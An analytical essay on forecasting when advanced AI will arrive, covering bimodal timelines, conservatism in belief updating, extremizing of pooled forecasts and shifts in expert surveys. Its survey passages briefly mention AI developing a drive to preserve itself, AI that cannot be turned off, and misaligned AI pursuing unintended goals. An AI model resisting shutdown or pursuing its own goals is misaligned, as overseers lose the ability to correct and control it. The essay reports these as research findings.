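When a possible loss is enormous, a small error in its probability changes the expected loss by a large amount. Lowering the estimated chance of extinction from 1% to 0.01% cuts the expected deaths from 80 million to 800,000, and nobody can measure which estimate is right. Even if a danger is large, a particular policy may not reduce it. Sarma and colleagues note that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability. They recommend asking forecasters how the probability would differ under different policies.

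Mixing up importance and probability can make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Ord (2026) says in *Broad Timelines* that people who worry about AI, and people who promote it, stress that the world could change within a few years, while more cautious people reply that 10 or 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own forecast. Even the most likely period can be a poor guide for planning. According to Ord, the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, implies a 28% chance of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be unprepared in almost two-thirds of cases.

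Ord concludes that society needs projects suited to both early and late arrival, and suspects that people who work on AI risk may already be betting too heavily on early arrival. In a reply to *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one reader agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still work on projects suited to early arrival, because effort does the most good there.

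### Forecasts that fill the middle

Many forecasters who take an intelligence explosion seriously still spread their probability smoothly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If we draw straight lines between these points, he gives roughly 32% to the years from 2032 to 2045, a period that the two-peaked example rules out.

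Alexander's figures also conflict with Patel's claim that the yearly chance will collapse. They imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2027, its chance of arriving stays at about 6% a year until 2045. Yet he accepts much of the reasoning behind the two-peaked view. He expects a shortage of compute around 2028, and says that AI's work on AI research could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical". These beliefs are compatible with a smooth forecast because he is unsure about so much else. If a forecaster doesn't know when the shortage will begin, how much it will matter or how much AI will help with research, each combination of possibilities gives a different date, and the dates spread across the years between the two peaks.

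Kokotajlo's forecast has one peak as well. Ord reports that its most likely year is 2028, its median is 2030, and its middle 80% runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, anyone who gives a narrow range must be nearly sure that the others are wrong.

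Forecasts of how good or bad the future will be can also have two peaks. Lovre writes in *why i do not have bimodal prediction on future value* that the usual story among people who worry about AI implies that humanity will achieve either almost none of its potential or almost all of it. Lovre expects AI to become powerful more gradually, and the future to remain a compromise among many groups, as the present is.

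Forecasters on the website Metaculus seem to agree with Lovre about the size of the change. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* reports their probabilities for five possible worlds in 2050. They give 10% to AI that fizzles, 60% to a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and 30% to AI that improves itself far beyond human control. They split the 60% evenly between a good version and a dystopia, and the 30% into 18% for abundance and 12% for extinction. So they give most of their probability to a middling amount of change, but expect that change to turn out either well or badly.

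### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and at a similar pace rather than in a sudden break. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products that companies build with it and from the slower process of people adopting those products and changing how they work. A high test score measures only the model. Narayanan told O'Reilly that, according to OpenAI, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day.

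On this account, a middling future is the normal one, because even a sudden invention reaches the economy gradually. The figures on reasoning models are weak evidence for the general claim because they cover one feature of one product at one time. Growth in spending, however, does not look gradual. 80,000 Hours reports that revenue from the most advanced AI grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold annual rate in the first nine months of 2026. Slow diffusion may also hold back the feedback process less than it holds back the rest of the economy, because an AI company can start using its own model the day it is ready.

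Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research would also run into outside obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the outline of a July 2026 talk, Narayanan (2026) calls his and Kapoor's framework correct "unless/until there’s a discontinuity". That is a large exception, since the dispute is about whether there will be a discontinuity.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Its writers included Kokotajlo and two other writers of *AI 2027*. They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that things will not be normal at all if it arrives within a decade. They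 thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early 2029 would probably look much like 2025. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

One of their shared expectations, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 OpenAI claimed one of its models had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems.

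The real disagreement was about how strong AGI would come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't reach that level in a laboratory and will have to learn from long use in the world. The others expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI succeeded at improving itself.

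They have also argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. If so, a reader who can't decide between the two views should have a forecast with two peaks, even if each view alone implies only one. Averaging the two sides' dates would give a year that neither view supports.

### Evidence that could separate the two pictures

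The joint statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of its writers looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. If the fast and slow scenarios look alike until AI research is largely automated, most news before then will be consistent with both.

How fast AI writes code is a poor guide to how much it speeds up AI research. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, 4 times as fast. But if coding is half of a researcher's job, even a twentyfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job less than twice as fast. A better test will come if the growth of compute slows around 2029. If AI keeps improving at the old rate with less new hardware, automated research must be making up the difference. The feedback from AI into AI research is weak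 if progress slows too.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. By contrast, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow world in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks independently) still disappoint people well after 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful by early 2026, which is evidence against that world, at least for programming.

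This evidence bears on whether AGI will come early, but it doesn't show whether the remaining probability forms a second peak or a long tail, and medians can't either. Researchers could ask forecasters directly whether AGI is more likely to arrive in 2055 than in 2038. Anyone whose forecast has two peaks like those in the example has to say yes, and should be able to explain what would make the chance rise again after so long a gap.

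## The case that forecasters move too little

Some researchers think forecasters more often change their minds too little than too much, even when they learn something important. If they are right, advice to be moderate will make forecasts worse, because it assumes that forecasters usually go too far. Todd's finding that most forecasts underestimated recent AI progress fits this view. The laboratory evidence for it is older than Kahneman and Tversky's work on prediction, and much of it comes from a simple task with poker chips.

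### Four chips that count as one

One bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws a chip from it 12 times, putting the chip back each time. Eight of the draws are red and four are blue. Most people say the chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag is about 70%, according to Wikipedia's *Conservatism (belief revision)*.

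As with the bent coin, only the difference between the two counts matters, and here it is four. Each of the four extra red chips multiplies the odds for the red bag by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds are therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the right answer is 97%. People who answer 70% have moved only as far as one red chip would justify, since one chip gives odds of 7 to 3.

The psychologist Ward Edwards called people's tendency to revise their opinions too little conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968), he estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. He thought the main cause was that people understood what each observation meant but had trouble combining several.

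Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people were less conservative when each chip was less informative. This fits Augenblick and colleagues' later finding that people overreact to the weakest signals. Participants were most accurate when they estimated odds on a logarithmic scale, where every red chip moves the estimate by the same distance, so people can add evidence instead of multiplying it.

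People may revise their beliefs too little in the chip experiments because they are used to evidence that overlaps. News reports about a technology often repeat one another, so it is sensible to discount each new one. In the experiments, however, each chip is put back before the next draw, so every draw provides separate evidence.

A single round can also make caution look better than it is. Suppose the experimenter has picked the mostly red bag, but five of the first six chips are blue. The correct probability for the red bag is then 3%. Someone who says 45% will get a better Brier score on this round, despite making worse use of the evidence. But after draws like these, the bag is mostly blue about 30 times as often as it is mostly red, so answering 45% scores much worse over many rounds.

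### Growth that outruns intuition

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) found that people also move too little when they extend a trend. They showed participants the start of a series that grew exponentially, multiplying by the same factor at each step, and asked what value it would reach in 1979. Ninety percent gave an answer less than half the correct value.

A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describes the pattern in these answers. People extended the series by a constant factor that was far too small, and seeing more of the series didn't improve their forecasts. If the true factor was e^b, they used roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For a series that doubles every year, a β of 0.2 gives a factor of 2^0.2, or growth of about 15% a year.

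| Years ahead | Actual value, if it starts at 1 and doubles yearly | Intuitive estimate, if β is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 16 |

The same error makes forecast dates too late. Suppose a technology must become 1,024 times as powerful before it is useful, and its power doubles every year. It will be ready in 10 years, but someone with a β of 0.2 will expect it in 50. Five years later, five doublings remain, and this person will expect to wait another 25 years. Their predicted date has moved 20 years earlier in five years, although the technology has improved at a steady rate. A group of such forecasters would be repeatedly surprised and would keep shortening their timelines.

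*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw exponential change as a decreasing series, in either numbers or graphs. About a quarter of the participants who saw numbers gave statistically correct answers. So people may judge a technology's progress better from the falling cost of a calculation than from the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

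These experiments assume that growth continues, but real growth runs into limits. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) points out that a curve that levels off may be a better model in the long run. Someone who underestimates exponential growth could then make an accurate forecast by accident. Also, if every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in ability. Specialists who plot trends on a logarithmic scale don't have to rely on intuition, so this bias probably explains the public's surprise better than specialists' forecasts.

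### One piece of news, two questions

The same person can react too little or too much to the same news, depending on the question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) showed this with 279 people and imaginary firms. Good firms' share prices grew by 100 a month on average, and bad firms' by 0, with a lot of random variation. Participants knew this and what proportion of firms were good. They saw one month's growth for a firm, then estimated either the probability that the firm was good or its growth in the following month.

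Both questions have the same numerical answer. If there is a 67% chance that the firm is good, its expected growth is 0.67 × 100 + 0.33 × 0, or 67. The correct average change in estimates was 23.4 points for both questions. But participants underreacted when judging the type of firm, moving their estimates by 14.6 points on average, and overreacted when forecasting its growth, moving them by 31.9.

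Some participants used rules of thumb that ignored most of the information. For example, suppose half of all firms are good, monthly growth has a standard deviation of 100, and this firm grew by 120. The right answer to both questions is about 67. The table shows the forecast each of three common rules gives in this case, and how often people's answers matched each rule across the whole experiment.

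| Rule of thumb | Forecast in this example | Share of answers about the type of firm | Share of growth forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the news | 50 | 30% | 23% |
| Assume the firm is certainly good | 100 | 3% | 21% |
| Expect the same growth again | 120 | 3% | 12% |

When Fan and colleagues excluded cases that matched either of the last two rules, the gap between the two kinds of question shrank by 36%. They think people rely on whichever number looks most like the answer they have to give. Last month's growth looks like a forecast of next month's growth, but not like a probability. To test this, they described a firm's type as its long-run average profit, and people began using the two rules for questions about type too. When they asked for the forecast as a probability that revenue would rise, the gap disappeared.

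Harder arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the gap. It remained in another version where people made their forecast with their own probability still on the screen and could have typed the same number again. But the overreaction depends on the setting. In a version where prices either went up or down, and people forecast the probability of each, they underreacted on both questions on average, though less when forecasting.

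Whether current methods can lead to AGI is a question about an underlying state, like the type of firm, while how much next year's systems will improve is a question about an outcome. If the results carry over to AI forecasting, people who see an impressive new system will change their views too little on whether current methods can lead to AGI, but many will expect next year's improvement to be just as large. Asking them for the probability that a system will pass a particular test, instead of how much it will improve, might reduce the overreaction.

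### Two weak signs of a rare event

People can also go wrong by averaging pieces of evidence that they should combine. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) gives the example of a genetic trait found in 1% of newborns. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, compared with 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are independent in the sense that, once we know whether a baby has the trait, one test's result doesn't help us predict the other's. How likely is a baby who tests positive on both to have the trait?

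The odds start at 1 to 99. Test A raises them to 70 to 30, which means multiplying them by 231. Test B alone would raise them to 20 to 80, a multiplication by 24.75. Together they give

odds = (1/99) × 231 × 24.75 = 57.75,

or a probability of 98.3%. Test B looks unimpressive because most babies who test positive on it don't have the trait, but a result that raises the chance from 1% to 20% is strong evidence.

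Piccione and Rubinstein gave students a version that described the trait only as very rare, so any answer of at least 91% counted as correct. Only 3% of the 93 students got it right. A fifth averaged the two figures and said 45%, and 14% of the students multiplied them to get 14%, which is less than either test implies alone. The researchers didn't pay students for accuracy, and say their survey can't show how common each method is in the population. But they report that the correct answer also surprised many of their colleagues.

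Two modest warnings can justify an extreme forecast of a rare disaster or breakthrough. If each of two independent signs would on its own raise the chance of an event from 1% to 20%, together they raise it to 86%, but if the second merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 20%. Two high test scores from the same AI system probably repeat each other in part, so a forecaster has to judge how much the second adds.

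Averaging can also keep a whole society from learning the truth. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine newcomers who each receive a private clue, hear one other person's opinion and average the two probabilities. If clues are right two-thirds of the time, long-run opinions all stay between one-third and two-thirds, and a third of people lean towards the wrong answer. Nobody becomes more confident than a single clue would justify, even though the population's clues together are enough to settle the question.

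### Why an average can be too cautious

When many people forecast the same event, the average of their probabilities is often too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that this happens partly because errors near the ends of the scale have more room on one side. If the best forecast is 95%, a person's forecast can be at most five points too high but can easily be 25 points too low. Forecasts of 99%, 95% and 70% average 88%. Their median, 95%, doesn't have this problem.

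The other reason affects the median too. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and sensibly stays nearer the middle to allow for what they don't know. The group knows more than any member, so its forecast should be more confident than theirs, but averaging keeps all of their individual caution.

Extremizing corrects this by moving the combined forecast away from 50%. A common formula is

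p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the average and a is a number greater than 1. The formula raises the odds to the power a. If p is 70% and a is 2.5, the odds of 7/3 become (7/3)^2.5, or about 8.3 to 1, so p′ is 89%. An average of 60% becomes 73%, 20% becomes 3%, and 50% stays where it is.

The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. For the three people described earlier, who each went from even odds to 70%, a should be 3 if their evidence was separate and 1 if they had all read the same report. Setting a at 2.5 therefore assumes a group has about 2.5 times as much evidence as a typical member.

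People who forecast AGI share much of their evidence, so fifty of them may have only slightly more information than one, and extremizing their average would produce more confidence than the evidence supports. A value of a that worked well on past questions might fail here, and finding a better one would take many resolved questions about AI. In Lamm and Trommsdorff's study, groups that talked until they agreed ended up much further from 50% than their members' average had been, so applying the formula to a forecast reached this way might correct for the same thing twice.

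The formula also uses 50% as the starting point. In the genetic example, the average of 70% and 20% is 45%, which extremizing would lower to 38%, although the right answer is 98.3%. The evidence had raised the probability from 1%, so the correction should have raised it further. Suppose forecasters give AGI an average 20% chance of arriving by some date. The standard formula lowers this to 3%. But if two of them would have said 1% without specific evidence, and each independently reached 20%, their combined forecast should be 86%. Before extremizing a forecast about AGI, we therefore need to know what people would have believed without the evidence, and there is no agreed answer.

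### What the two accounts dispute

People neglect the base rate, according to the bias account, and cling to their earlier opinion, according to Edwards. Both claims could be true, because people in the chip task start at 50%, where ignoring the base rate makes no difference. The task can therefore show that people make too little use of new evidence, but not whether they also make too little use of what they knew before.

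Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, argue from Griffin and Tversky's data that people do both. In their model of base-rate neglect, a person weighs the new evidence correctly but gives too little weight to their earlier belief:

new odds = strength of the evidence × (old odds)^α,

where α is less than 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and someone is 90% sure that a technology will arrive by a certain date. They then see evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if it will. Their odds should rise from 9 to 13.5, or 93%. Instead they shrink the 9 to 3 before multiplying by 1.5, which gives odds of 4.5, or 82%. Good news has made them less confident.

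If equally good news keeps coming, a correct forecaster approaches certainty, but this person's forecast settles at 69%. One equally strong piece of bad news then lowers it to 50%, when it should fall only to 60%. This person overreacts to the latest news, yet their forecast is still too moderate given the whole record. Observers who look only at the swings will conclude that the forecaster should react less to news, while those who compare the forecast with all the evidence will conclude that it is too moderate.

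The research on conservatism contradicts both the idea that an extreme probability is itself a sign of bias and any general advice to move forecasts towards the middle. In the chip task, the correct answer is 97%, and people err by giving a more moderate one. But both sides can accept Griffin and Tversky's point that people overrate a single striking demonstration and underrate a long run of modest results.

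An individual's forecast may need the opposite correction from a group's average. Suppose each member of a group has evidence that justifies 70%, and their combined evidence justifies 89%. If every member is overconfident and says 85%, the group's average should be raised slightly, to 89%, even though each member should have said 70%.

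## How far apart AI forecasts are and which way they have moved

Only some forecasts about AI are extreme, so explanations of why forecasts go to extremes apply only partly to AI. A few well-known people give probabilities close to 0 or 1, but most experts in surveys give more moderate answers, which differ widely. The dates they expect have mostly moved earlier, though some have moved later.

### A tournament that changed few minds

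In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about catastrophes would move closer to agreement by debating them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and disease. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organizers then formed mixed teams, and in the last stage each mixed team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

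After months of discussion, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap had hardly narrowed. This is surprising if people in opposed camps mainly need to hear each other's arguments to move closer, as some research on group discussion suggests. The participants may have heard the arguments before. They also had little to lose by keeping their forecasts, since nobody can score the question until 2100. In a later project, people from both sides looked together for the source of the disagreement.

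An expert at 3% gives odds of about 1 to 32, and a superforecaster at 0.38% gives odds of about 1 to 262. The expert's odds are eight times as high. A little more than five extra heads from the bent coin described earlier would account for that difference, so the two groups could disagree this much without reading the evidence very differently. If "extreme" means far from 50%, the superforecasters gave the more extreme answer, although the experts' answer was more alarming.

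Some individuals now give much higher numbers. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that problems with misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) would disrupt ordinary life within a year. His figure is higher and covers a shorter period, but it includes milder outcomes, such as a major war that most people survive. Neither figure can be taken as the view of AI researchers in general, because both men work on AI safety and chose to speak up.

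### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Many of the questions ask for a middle estimate, a low one that the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

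These ranges allow the researchers to separate two kinds of variation, using the formula

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between forecasters' averages.

Suppose half the experts expect a technology around 2035 and half around 2055, and each expert's own forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years. Each expert's average is 10 years from the overall average of 2045, so the variance between experts is 10², or 100. The variance within each forecast is also 100, so disagreement between experts accounts for half the total variance. If both camps were more confident, with a standard deviation of only three years for each expert, the variance within forecasts would be 9 and disagreement would account for 92% of the total.

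Murphy and colleagues found that, averaged over all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among the experts.

The experts may still be too confident. If they trusted every colleague's forecast as much as their own, they would adopt the whole panel's combined distribution. With a split like this one, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical member's forecast. An expert who gives a narrower range is implicitly claiming to know something that most of the others don't, which may be true of some experts but can't be true of all of them.

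Professional background explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts did. The public expected the least. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 10%.

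The gap was much wider between the panel and the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the experts rejected dates that early. Anyone who learned about AI forecasts mainly from interviews with company heads would think the field expected AGI much sooner than it did. The company heads could still turn out to be right and the panel wrong.

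### Two camps or one broad crowd

A quarter of the expert panel gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and a quarter gave less than 30%. If the answers had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those cutoffs would have been 75% and 25%, so the experts disagreed about as much as if they had each picked a probability at random. These figures don't show how the answers between 30% and 81% were distributed, so the experts may have formed two camps with few people in between, or their views may have covered the whole range.

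In another question, the experts estimated how likely AI progress by 2030 was to look slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI stays close to its 2025 abilities. On average, they gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The moderate scenario would have received much less if most experts had expected one of the extremes, so this is good evidence against a two-peaked forecast for 2030. It doesn't rule out a two-peaked forecast of when AGI will arrive, because the argument for two peaks concerned what happens over several decades if current methods run out of chips and researchers.

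Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes two camps. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The paper contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99%, with LeCun, who gives practically zero. To find out why experts differ, Field asked 111 people who work on AI or study it to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. People who thought AI would remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

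Beliefs can form two clusters even if people don't divide into two groups. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Most people also didn't answer at the extremes of the scale. The standard deviations for the nine statements ranged from 1.03 to 1.32, compared with 2 if half the respondents had answered 1 and half 5, and 1.41 if they had used all five answers equally. There could still be two milder groups, one around 2 and one around 4.

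Respondents differed most on questions about control. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where 1 means strong disagreement, while other academics averaged 2.93. Safety researchers were also more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57, compared with 2.40 for the academics). Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought the risks were overstated.

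The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the literature on AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help communicate the risks. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The findings are also limited because only 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and the sample included at most ten safety researchers, largely from Field's own fellowship program.

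People's beliefs also matched what they wanted. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. We'd expect this pattern if a single feeling about AI shaped people's judgments of both its risks and its benefits. We'd also expect it if people reasoned well, since someone who is sure that AI can be turned off has less reason to delay it.

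### Ranges that cannot all be right

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for forecasts because he kept meeting people with very confident opinions about AI. He remarks in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) that these people would have been just as confident five years earlier. He asked 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies, and readers answered with ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the truth. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025), he told them that they were probably overconfident, although it was too early to score any of the answers.

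We can detect overconfidence this early because ranges that don't overlap can't all contain the truth. Suppose 100 people forecast the score that the best AI system will get on a test. Half are 90% sure it will be between 10 and 30, and the other half are 90% sure it will be between 50 and 80. At least 50 people will be wrong whatever the score turns out to be, but if all 100 were well calibrated, we'd expect only about ten to be wrong on an average question.

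One question isn't enough to show that Carlini's readers are overconfident, since even well-calibrated people may share a mistake and all miss at once. With 30 questions, we can find the value for each question that falls inside the most ranges. If these values lie inside 60% of the ranges on average, the readers' 90% ranges will contain the truth at most 60% of the time. The check can't identify which readers are overconfident. Nor can it show that anyone is well calibrated, because people who all give the same narrow range will pass even if they are all wrong. Carlini's readers also chose to take part, so they may not resemble other people who follow AI.

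### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. It also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that outdo people at every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, although Sarma and colleagues say the second milestone also requires the economy to adopt the machines.

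The 69-year gap may exist because "tasks" made respondents think of work such as translating a page or writing some code, while "occupations" made them think of surgeons and judges. Whatever the reason, a journalist could use the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to match people in about 25 years or in almost a century.

Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asked some people for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the chance within a given number of years. Both groups were giving points on the same curve, but those who gave years implied earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such differences in framing at 10 to 15 years. A difference that large between two surveys could be mistaken for a major change in opinion, so only surveys that use the same question in the same form can show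 whether opinion has moved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 for AGI, based on answers from April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected if that happened. The median therefore doesn't mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. For example, a panelist who gives an 80% chance that it happens, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, so their even-odds date must be some years later.

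The definition also makes the forecast date later. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that did all this at six times the cost of human labor wouldn't count. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 by a looser definition might therefore not disagree with the panel.

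The three-scenario question about 2030 is more open to dispute, because it asked which scenario the average panelist would choose in 2030 as the closest match to reality, rather than asking directly what AI would be able to do. A world slightly closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" would count as rapid even if much of the rapid scenario hadn't happened, so the 23% for rapid progress is not the chance that everything in that scenario comes true. The wording could also make the figure too low, since someone who expects rapid progress might doubt that the other panelists would admit it. But the method gives a definite way to settle a question that people might otherwise argue about endlessly.

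### Which way the dates have moved

Over the longest period for which we have comparable surveys, AI researchers' forecasts barely changed and then moved much earlier. AI Impacts' median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On Metaculus, according to Sarma and colleagues, the expected arrival of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025.

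The AI Futures Project's forecasts, by contrast, first moved later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-writers were working on their scenario. By December he did not expect even an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, until late 2029. The project's new forecasting model gave still later dates. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported the model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than the old model's.

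The direction reversed in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder earlier by about a year and a half. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports a similar change for Lifland. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident because of better evidence. Less than three months later, their dates for a superhuman AI researcher jumped to 2027.

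| Forecaster and milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts survey, every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, AGI | About 50 years away (around 2020) | About 5 years away (2025) |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 (before the scenario came out) | 2028 (April 2025) |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
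| Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 (December 2025) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

The forecasters share much of their evidence, so the rows are not independent. The rows also concern different milestones, so only dates within the same row can safely be compared.

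The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel moved much less. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is a change comparable to the rise of human beings. Among participants who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of those participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by that much.

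The gap between the averages of these experts and superforecasters also narrowed, from 0.36 to 0.17. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. So opinion on this question moved towards a larger effect, but it gathered around "technology of the century" rather than the top of the scale.

Even the jump in November 2026 looks like a move towards an extreme only for some deadlines. Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. If he now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, his probability for "before 2029" has risen from 50% towards 100%. His probability for "before 2028" has gone from below 50% to above it, and may be no further from 50% than it was.

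### Catching up or overreacting

The November update used several methods, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in a straight line, extended AI workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and kept only those runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. Much of the evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, so the agreement between these results is less impressive than it looks. If METR overestimated the speed-up there, several of the methods would be wrong together. Naam, who relies on data from OpenAI and Google instead, thinks the trend in real research work points to much later dates.

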